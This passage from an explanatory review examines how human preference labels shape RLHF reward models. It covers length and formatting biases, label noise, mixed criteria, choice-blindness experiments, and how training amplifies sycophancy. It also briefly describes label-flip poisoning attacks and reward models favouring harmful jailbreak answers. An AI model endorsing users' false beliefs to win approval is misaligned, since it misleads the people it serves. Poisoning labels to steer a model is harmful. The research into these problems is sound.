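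People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, as expected if flattery made no difference, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. Across the five features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (–0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (+0.36). Reward models' choices matched people's most closely on lists. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, a response with a list beat one without in 65.5% of cases.

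Flattery may still affect people despite these results. With 100 pairs, the true figure could easily be 40% or 60%. The rewrites were also crude. One began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later praised the user's "insightful question". Milder flattery might be more effective because people are less likely to notice it.

The effect of length on people also seems fairly small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a "consistent but modest" tendency to choose longer responses, and Hosking and colleagues found that people liked longer responses only until they became repetitive. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four AI judges favoured longer responses, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The same study found that the number of citations had a strongly negative effect on people's preferences but not on AI judges' preferences. Replacing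 human annotators with AI judges would therefore change which unstated features affect the labels.

### Recovering features from existing labels

Experiments in which researchers rewrite responses can only test features the researchers have thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features without choosing them in advance, and applied it to seven datasets. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions.

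The first step is to find how paired responses differ. Software converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four for each. They do not use data on which response people chose in this training.

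Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for instance "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with the numbers from the autoencoder. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features.

Finally, the researchers test whether each feature predicts people's choices, using an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

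P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^–(a + b × feature + c × length gap))

Here b measures how well the feature predicts the choice between two responses of the same length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate. For example, a change of +19 percentage points means that responses with the feature win about 59.5% of the time against responses without it, which win the other 40.5%. These are some of the larger effects:

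| Dataset | People favoured | People disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (–31); cautious, noncommittal framing (–21) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (–48); emphasis on sustainability (–34) |
| Anthropic's early dataset | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (–14); helping with violent or illegal requests (–14) |
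| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (–14); asserting definitive opinions (–8) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10); slang (+7) | Brief replies without substance (–12) |

Few of these tastes are shared across all the datasets, though the Reddit data consists of upvotes on comments and is only loosely comparable with the others. Arena visitors tend to like an informal tone, while PRISM participants tend to dislike it. Arena visitors also vote against refusals, often in favour of sexual or violent content, whereas Anthropic's annotators preferred responses that did not help with violent or illegal requests. The datasets differ in their prompts, participants and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast. A developer who combines them may be training on contradictory labels.

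The features explain some datasets much better than others. They predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena but only 30% on Anthropic's dataset, so they leave most of what predicts choices in Anthropic's data undescribed.

The sustainability result shows how easily these features can be misread. Annotators in Community Alignment were much less likely to choose responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually unrelated to the request. One user asked for outfits for a formal event, and the losing response began by saying that sustainability should be "at the forefront of fashion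 choices". Annotators were probably rejecting an irrelevant lecture, but a reward model could learn to penalise environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

### Asking a language model why people chose

Another approach is to show a language model the two responses and the label, and ask it to explain the choice. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) did this with GPT-4o on 18,319 Arena comparisons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different phrases, which they grouped into 21 common categories. The most frequent were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

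More than 89% of the phrases GPT-4o used to explain people's choices fall into the 21 categories. The researchers report this as the share of variation in people's preferences that the categories capture, but it measures how varied the model's explanations are. They also showed comparisons to 50 people and asked why someone else had made each choice. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, which shows that the reasons are plausible but doesn't establish that they are true. If a voter skimmed two answers and picked the longer one, both GPT-4o and an outside observer might well attribute the choice to the answer's thoroughness.

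*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tests how well written principles predict people's choices. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each principle to many pairs of responses, and the researchers keep those that most often pick the response people chose.

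One analysis tested 400 principles for signs of bias. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices 57.1% of the time on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The model applied this principle to about 97% of pairs, so it was presumably just picking the longer response in each. A principle called "is more thorough" might have matched about as well without implying a fault in the annotators. Among pairs where it applied, choosing neutrality over information matched 58.0% of choices on PRISM but only 40.8% on Arena. Movva and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method, which makes it more credible.

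A principle can predict labels even if nobody followed it. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of 648 comparisons and used their method to derive principles from half of them. Those principles matched 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34% for a model without them. No annotator had tried to choose the worse response. The researchers also note that different sets of principles may fit the same labels equally well.

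### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user already believes even when it is false, is the most studied of these effects. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this tendency passes from labels to a trained model.

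When a user states a false belief, some possible responses agree with it and others correct it. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, people prefer the agreeing one with some probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 – p)). If the average log-odds across all such pairs is positive, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction, and a small amount of training against those scores will make the language model agree more often.

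The average log-odds can favour correction even when people lean towards agreement in most pairs. Suppose people prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, for log-odds of 0.20 each. In the tenth, the agreeing response is so absurd that 95% of people prefer the correction, for log-odds of –2.94. The average is –0.11, so training will reduce sycophancy. If only 80% prefer the correction in the tenth pair, the average rises to 0.04 and training will increase sycophancy. The calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula can match people's choices exactly. If it can't, training may not reproduce a small bias in the labels.

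To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This confirms that the scores affect behaviour, but not that annotators caused the scores, since a reward model may also score a false answer higher because it hasn't learned the true one.

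Annotators might favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and believe the agreeing response is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason should matter most when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they do on Arena and in PRISM. They have not tested this, but it might help explain why flattery had no visible effect in the rewriting experiment, where a language model wrote the opinions and people judged the responses to them.

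### Bias or genuine taste?

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may predict choices without causing them. Experiments that rewrite responses can show that a feature influences choices, but that doesn't necessarily make its influence a bias. Someone who picks the shorter of two equally accurate answers because it is shorter has chosen what they wanted. The same may be true of someone who picks a warm reply over a cold one after a bereavement.

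Hosking and colleagues' result on confident wording is the clearest case of bias, because the workers were trying to find factual errors and an assertive tone apparently made them miss some. An annotator who shares a user's false belief is also making a mistake by their own standards, if they want the answer to be true. There is often no such standard for judging a preference about length or layout.

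Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Learning this preference from 16 of an annotator's conversations slightly improved predictions of their choices in other conversations, by up to 1.1 points of AUROC. This suggests a lasting difference between people, though a habit of skimming could also lead someone to choose lists consistently.

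To find out whether people choose lists to save effort, researchers could have them check the content of both responses before choosing. If they no longer favour the list, they were probably using it as a shortcut. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who had first checked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. This result is also ambiguous, because checking for errors may have made people care about things they would normally ignore. Researchers could also show people what had influenced them and let them revise their choices, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with the bets. People will probably want to change their answer if they learn that they overlooked a false claim, but may not if they learn that they favoured the shorter response.

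Removing a feature's influence without such evidence can remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both made the models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Experts' choices can also reflect qualities that nobody has listed. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to judge them. The lawyers favoured the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time when they compared two directly, but only 54.2% of the time when they scored documents against a detailed rubric written by other legal experts.

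## What do unreliable or mixed labels do to the trained model?

Random mistakes damage a reward model less than one might expect, if the developer has enough labels. Mistakes biased in the same direction do more damage, and so can sincere labels from people who want different things. Collecting more labels doesn't solve either of these problems.

### How random flips shrink the scores

In the example about the capital of France, people prefer the longer answer, B, with probability p = 0.8. Suppose that a slip then reverses each label with probability e. A label will favour B if the annotator preferred B and didn't slip, or preferred A and did:

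observed rate = (1 – e)p + e(1 – p) = (1 – 2e)p + e

If e is 0.2, the error rate that would explain the three-day retest, the observed rate is 0.68. A reward model that fits this rate exactly will still score B higher, but by 0.754 instead of 1.386. Random flips leave the order of two responses unchanged as long as e is below 0.5, and at 0.5 the labels contain no information.

| True preference for B | Observed with 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap |
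|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.405 | 0.241 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.386 | 0.754 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.944 | 1.208 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.595 | 1.349 |

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, no response can be preferred in more than 80% of them, so a direct comparison can't produce a gap above 1.386, even when the worse response gives dangerous medical advice that nobody would knowingly choose. If all gaps shrank in proportion, a developer could compensate by giving the scores more weight relative to the penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point. Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo because it leaves a disastrous answer scoring not much lower than a mediocre one.

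Flips also limit a reward model's measured accuracy, because the test labels contain flips too. Researchers usually measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Even if everyone agrees on every pair and the model always scores the preferred response higher, it will match only 80% of the labels. If people are divided 80–20, as in the Paris example, it can match at most 68%.

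Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Where people agree, a model that is right 90% of the time will match 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and one that is right 70% of the time will match 62%. To beat the 80% ceiling by more than luck, a model would have to predict the annotators' mistakes, which is impossible if the mistakes are random but quite possible if annotators tend to miss errors in confident answers.

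Random flips average out with enough labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that when a fraction e of labels is flipped, a method designed for noisy labels needs roughly 1/(1 – 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary training needs without noise. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% flipped and 25 times as many with 40% flipped.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested whether extra labels still help when many are wrong. They used a large reward model to judge 300,000 pairs of responses. In one version, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so 33.6% contradicted the judge's own ranking. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts.

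The judge's scores for the selected responses kept rising with the number of labels M, roughly in line with √(log M), with or without noise. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula fitted slightly less well with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise. The simulated errors fell mainly on close pairs and were not skewed in any one direction, so the result may not apply to errors that people share.

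### How much noise can a model tolerate?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model on labels with known error rates. A larger reward model again served as the judge, and they measured how often it rated the trained model's response above the original model's.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20–30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse. People often quote the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only when more than 40% of labels are wrong.

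It is uncertain how close real labels come to those rates. Gao and colleagues put the noise in human labels at 19–37%, citing the MT-Bench study. These figures match that study's rates of disagreement between annotators, which were 19% without ties and 37% with them. But even if all of the 19% disagreement came from independent mistakes, only about 11% of individual labels would be wrong.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random ones. About half of the random labels would have been right by chance, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning and difficult conversations, perhaps because safety comparisons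 are more clear-cut.

In a March 2026 experiment, a researcher reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's early dataset, then tested the resulting reward models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, halved when about 16.3% of labels were reversed in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed in one with 2 billion. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

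The researcher correctly concludes that the standard accuracy test can miss serious corruption. The flip formula predicts this, because random flips shrink gaps without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on order. The 4.5-point loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks. It is about a quarter of the 17.4 points lost when half of the labels were reversed, which leaves the model nothing to learn.

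With 32.6% of labels reversed, the larger model's gaps kept half their original size on average, although under the formula none should keep more than 35%. The formula assumes that a model reproduces the observed rates exactly, which a model may not do after a single pass through the training data.

The researcher also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, and had a separate model judge the results. With the original labels, selection raised the judge's score by 0.335. With half of the labels reversed, selection didn't raise the judge's score, but the reward model's own score for its picks still rose as it chose from more responses. The highest of many scores tends to rise with the number of candidates even when the scores are meaningless, so a developer who watches only the reward model's scores will see apparent progress whether or not the responses improve.

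Noisy labels may also make reward models rely more on simple features such as response length. In the paper's appendix, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed. The main text gives different figures, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. But their method at worst made the labels on close pairs random, whereas reversing all of those labels consistently teaches the model to prefer the slightly worse response. People who waver on close calls produce labels that are more like random ones. This difference still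 doesn't explain why reversing all the clearest labels did less harm, so the result needs repeating on other data.

### Errors that point the same way

Far fewer bad labels can cause problems if their errors all favour the same kind of response. In experiments on formatting, biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards a particular format. If annotators favour lists because lists look organised, collecting more labels will only give a more precise measure of that tendency.

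Training can then amplify the bias. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy assumes unlimited labels, so none of the effect comes from having too little data. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and annotators prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. If all endorsing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, that preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20 between the two scores. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by e^(0.20β), where β represents how strongly training favours high scores. The model then endorses the belief 41% of the time at β = 5 and 65% of the time at β = 10.

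The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. If it had done so in 0.1% of its answers, training at β = 10 would raise the rate to only 0.7%, so a model that is confident of the facts is fairly well protected.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every endorsing answer. In this example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the rate at 20%. But the developer has to know about the bias and detect endorsement reliably, and training may favor answers that the detector misclassifies.

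*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and comparing their labels won't reveal it. If everyone is tired and starts choosing the answer that is easier to skim, their agreement may even rise.

### When people want different things

Labels can distort a reward model even if nobody makes a mistake. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study labels that depend on hidden context, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they used. They show that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each response any score.

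With only two responses, this amounts to majority rule, which ignores how much people care. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. If everyone always picks their favourite, 60% of labels will favour A, and the reward model will score A higher. But B has the higher average benefit, at 4.0 (0.4 × 10) compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for A.

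Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns from the labels to mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but could leave a few unable to afford college.

Choosing the option with the highest average benefit isn't obviously right either. It assumes that a benefit of 10 for one person is comparable with a benefit of 1 for another, and it gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants to maximise average benefit can't assume that the scores measure it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick their favourite, no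 number of comparisons alone is enough to recover the ranking by average benefit in every case.

Inconsistent choices can help here by showing how strong people's preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses at random according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, so people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. In the example above, those who slightly prefer A would choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost never choose A. A would then get about 44% of the labels (0.6 × 0.73), and the reward model would correctly rank B higher. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators could lose this information. Real choices seem to contain some of this information, since participants in the three-day retest repeated their strong preferences more often than their weak ones.

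This information isn't always enough for RLHF to achieve the best possible average benefit. Gölz and colleagues find that, in the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to what RLHF achieves grows at least in proportion to how reliably people pick their favourites. It can grow exponentially when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. An alternative method, which looks for a mixture of responses that loses to no other mixture in head-to-head votes, has a much better worst case. These worst-case results don't show how much benefit is lost with typical users.

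*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry formula may not fit a group's pooled choices even if it fits each person's choices. The scores then depend partly on which responses the developer decides to compare.

Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The responses win their comparisons at these rates:

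| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to either of the others. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. Annotators could also make A win by misreporting their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, below A's. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but visitors to a public voting site might.

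Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking still matches the average benefit if hidden context causes variation that is independent and follows the same pattern for every response. Simple errors of judgement may meet this condition, but advice about Pell Grants doesn't, because people differ much more about it than about most other advice.

### Two criteria in one dataset

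Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed labels on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The combined data doesn't tell the reward model which criterion applied to each label. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

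| Training labels | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is much safer than the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it still favors the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. These answers are often helpful in the narrow sense that they do what the user asked, and the model gets no signal that harmlessness should take priority.

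The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, like those that Zhang and colleagues used to find divided pairs. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of jailbreaks, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since the same model did worse than the standard one (32.1%) when it used average scores. A simpler solution is to record the criterion with each label and train a separate model for each criterion, but that doesn't help when annotators interpret the same instruction differently without saying so.

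### Correcting for errors during training

If a developer knows how often labels flip, they can adjust the training penalty to compensate. Chowdhury and colleagues propose this version, in which e is again the flip rate:

corrected penalty = [(1 – e) × penalty for the recorded label – e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 – 2e)

Suppose an annotator prefers B, and the reward model gives B an 80% chance of being preferred. The ordinary penalty is 0.22 if the label is B and 1.61 if it is mistakenly flipped to A. If 20% of labels are flipped (e = 0.2), the corrected penalties are –0.24 and 2.07. Since the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (–0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary penalty for a correct label. On average, training therefore proceeds as if no labels had been flipped. However, individual penalties vary more, which is one reason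 the method needs more data.

The correction works well under the conditions it assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Reviews scored 0.99 on average with the corrected penalty, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with the ordinary one. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. They had added the flips themselves, so they knew the rate and that it was the same for every pair.

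In real data, the rate of flipped labels is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and checking the results on data left out of training, but that data also contains an unknown share of flipped labels. If 68% of labels favour B, the true rate could be 80% with a fifth of labels flipped, or people could really be divided 68–32. In the second case, correcting for 20% flips would inflate the majority to 80% and treat part of a sincere minority as mistakes.

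The assumption that every pair has the same flip rate is probably wrong too. Suppose people prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time, but their labels are flipped 10% of the time when the better response is longer and 30% of the time when it is shorter. The labels will favour the better response 74% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter. Correcting for the average flip rate of 20% changes these figures to 90% and 70%. Both should be 80%, so the correction has widened the effect of length from 12 points to 20.

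Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to solve this by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair. They base the estimate on the length of the responses, how predictable the language model finds the text, and how far apart its scores for the two responses are. Training then ignores a label whose estimated flip rate is 50%, and can teach the model the opposite of a label whose rate is higher.

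This could correct for slips that are more common with long texts. But Xu and colleagues assume that noise usually comes from influences outside the judgement itself, such as distraction. The model can't observe what the annotator intended, so it may treat an unusual preference as a slip and learn the opposite.

Some label flips are deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who reverse a small, chosen set of labels to steer a model towards behaviour they want, and proposes a training method that accounts for a limited number of such flips. A correction based on the overall flip rate offers little protection, because a few well-chosen flips barely change that rate.

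## Can people say accurately why they chose?

A label doesn't show why an annotator made a choice, and asking the annotator may not reveal the reason either. People can be confident but wrong when they explain their choices, and psychologists have collected examples since the 1970s.

### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known example of people failing to identify why they chose something. They showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

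Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining a choice usually can't observe what caused it, so they name a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the passage thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted that it would have much the same effect.

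A third experiment is closer to annotation. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but students who saw the cold version found them more irritating. They believed that these traits had made them dislike him, when their dislike had actually made the traits seem irritating. Annotators may do the same when they call a response inaccurate because they already dislike it, as Hosking and colleagues' workers probably did with responses to the wrong prompt.

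The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have looked from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed as good as the last. With identical pairs, this rule always ends at the far right, even though the person was judging quality throughout. In a published reply to Newell and Shanks, a philosopher adds that the participants had no good reason for their choice to report, because the stockings didn't differ. On this view, the experiment tests self-knowledge where it can't work. This is only partly reassuring for preference labels, since many pairs of AI responses are also hard to tell apart, and developers would most like explanations for those pairs.

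Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible as a cause. If so, an annotator who rejects a response because of an obvious false claim will probably say so, while one who was swayed by a confident tone will probably give some other reason.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends self-knowledge on different grounds, arguing that sceptics have confused observing a decision as one makes it with knowing what caused it. This distinction may defend introspection in general, but it helps developers less because they want to know what caused the choice.

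People may also know more about their choices than they can put into words. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, discuss studies in which people estimated how much weight they had given to each piece of information. The estimates bore little relation to their judgements. But people were quite accurate when researchers showed them several sets of weights and asked which looked most like their own. Ogilvie and Carruthers doubt that this proves people had used those weights consciously. Whether or not they did, a developer could fit a model to an annotator's choices and check whether the annotator recognises the resulting weights.

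### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows a pattern across a group, so it can't establish that any one person's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

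People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included what people said afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness". Some people justified the choice with features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the person in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

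The explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up their ordinary explanations too. The similarity doesn't establish this, because an invented reason can sound just like a true one, but it means a developer can't use confidence or detail to tell which explanations to trust.

### Swapping annotators' choices

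Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on people comparing AI responses. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's early dataset. They read the start of a conversation, saw two responses side by side and selected the better one. For ten of the pairs, the next page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Six times it was the response they had chosen, and four times it was the one they had rejected. The response wasn't labelled "A" or "B", and participants couldn't see the two responses together again.

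Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu sorted the justifications by which response they seemed to describe:

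| What the participant wrote | Example | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | "This is not the answer I selected" | 18 (9.0%) |
| Details that fit the original choice | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" | 69 (34.5%) |
| Details that fit the swapped response | "It provides a clear list of steps" | 42 (21.0%) |
| Only vague praise | "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

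Participants clearly justified the wrong response in only 21% of cases, so the 91% figure doesn't show that people will justify anything. Of the 111 justifications that were neither objections nor vague praise, 69 (62%) described the response the person had actually chosen. These participants may have barely looked at the new page and written from memory, so their reasons could be accurate. The vague justifications would fit almost any response, so a developer would learn very little from them even without a swap.

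These shares are less certain than the 91%. Language models first sorted the justifications, and a manual check followed. In a second round, other language models re-examined only the justifications that seemed to fit the swapped response, and Wu reclassified 13 of them. The other categories had no similar second round, so the 21% may be too low. Two answers to the same question often overlap, so the models may also have traced some justifications to the wrong response. Wu sorted only the justifications for swapped responses; sorting the genuine ones too would have shown how often the models make this mistake. Spotting an explicit objection is much easier, and the two models that did this agreed on every case.

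The sample was also small. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% assumes that the 200 swaps were independent, but all 18 objections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### What the swaps imply for labels

The experiment shows that people will often explain a choice they didn't make. Wu presents it as a challenge to the assumption that preferences are stable, but it bears less directly on that question, because someone can fail to notice a swap and still make the same choice next month. The software recorded each choice before swapping the response, so the swap did not corrupt any labels. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for labels, and can't be compared with the shares of reversed labels in Wu's experiment on reward models.

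Participants also had little reason to object. They were judging strangers' conversations with a chatbot and had to write a justification of a minimum length. Many probably had only weak preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's original labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation tools often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

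A swap could still affect later labels. In studies Wu cites, people's later choices between faces followed the swapped choice, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This fits the idea that people construct some preferences while answering.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

Nine of Wu's participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated such unreported swaps by measuring people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. People identified 83% of the swaps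 they had not reported, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened more at unreported swaps than when there was no swap.

Ten people reported none of the swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped picture. People can therefore knowingly write a false explanation because they think the task requires it.

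The evidence is less clear for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor remembered. Grassi and colleagues think this shows that people noticed, but another research team interpreted similar results as a sign of mental effort without awareness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original face experiment had confirmed people were not just afraid to speak up.

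Detection also depends heavily on what people are choosing between. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. Wu's 91% might also change a lot with longer responses or with pairs that differ more.

Wu considers it immaterial whether annotators notice that they are justifying the wrong response, because annotation platforms record only the label. It matters more to a developer who wants to use the explanations. If annotators knowingly justify the wrong response, a button for reporting mistakes could solve much of the problem, but it wouldn't help those who don't notice. Repeating Wu's experiment with such a button could show whether annotators notice.

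### Does explaining a choice change it?

Asking for reasons might also change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with 0.11 for the students who had analysed the jams.

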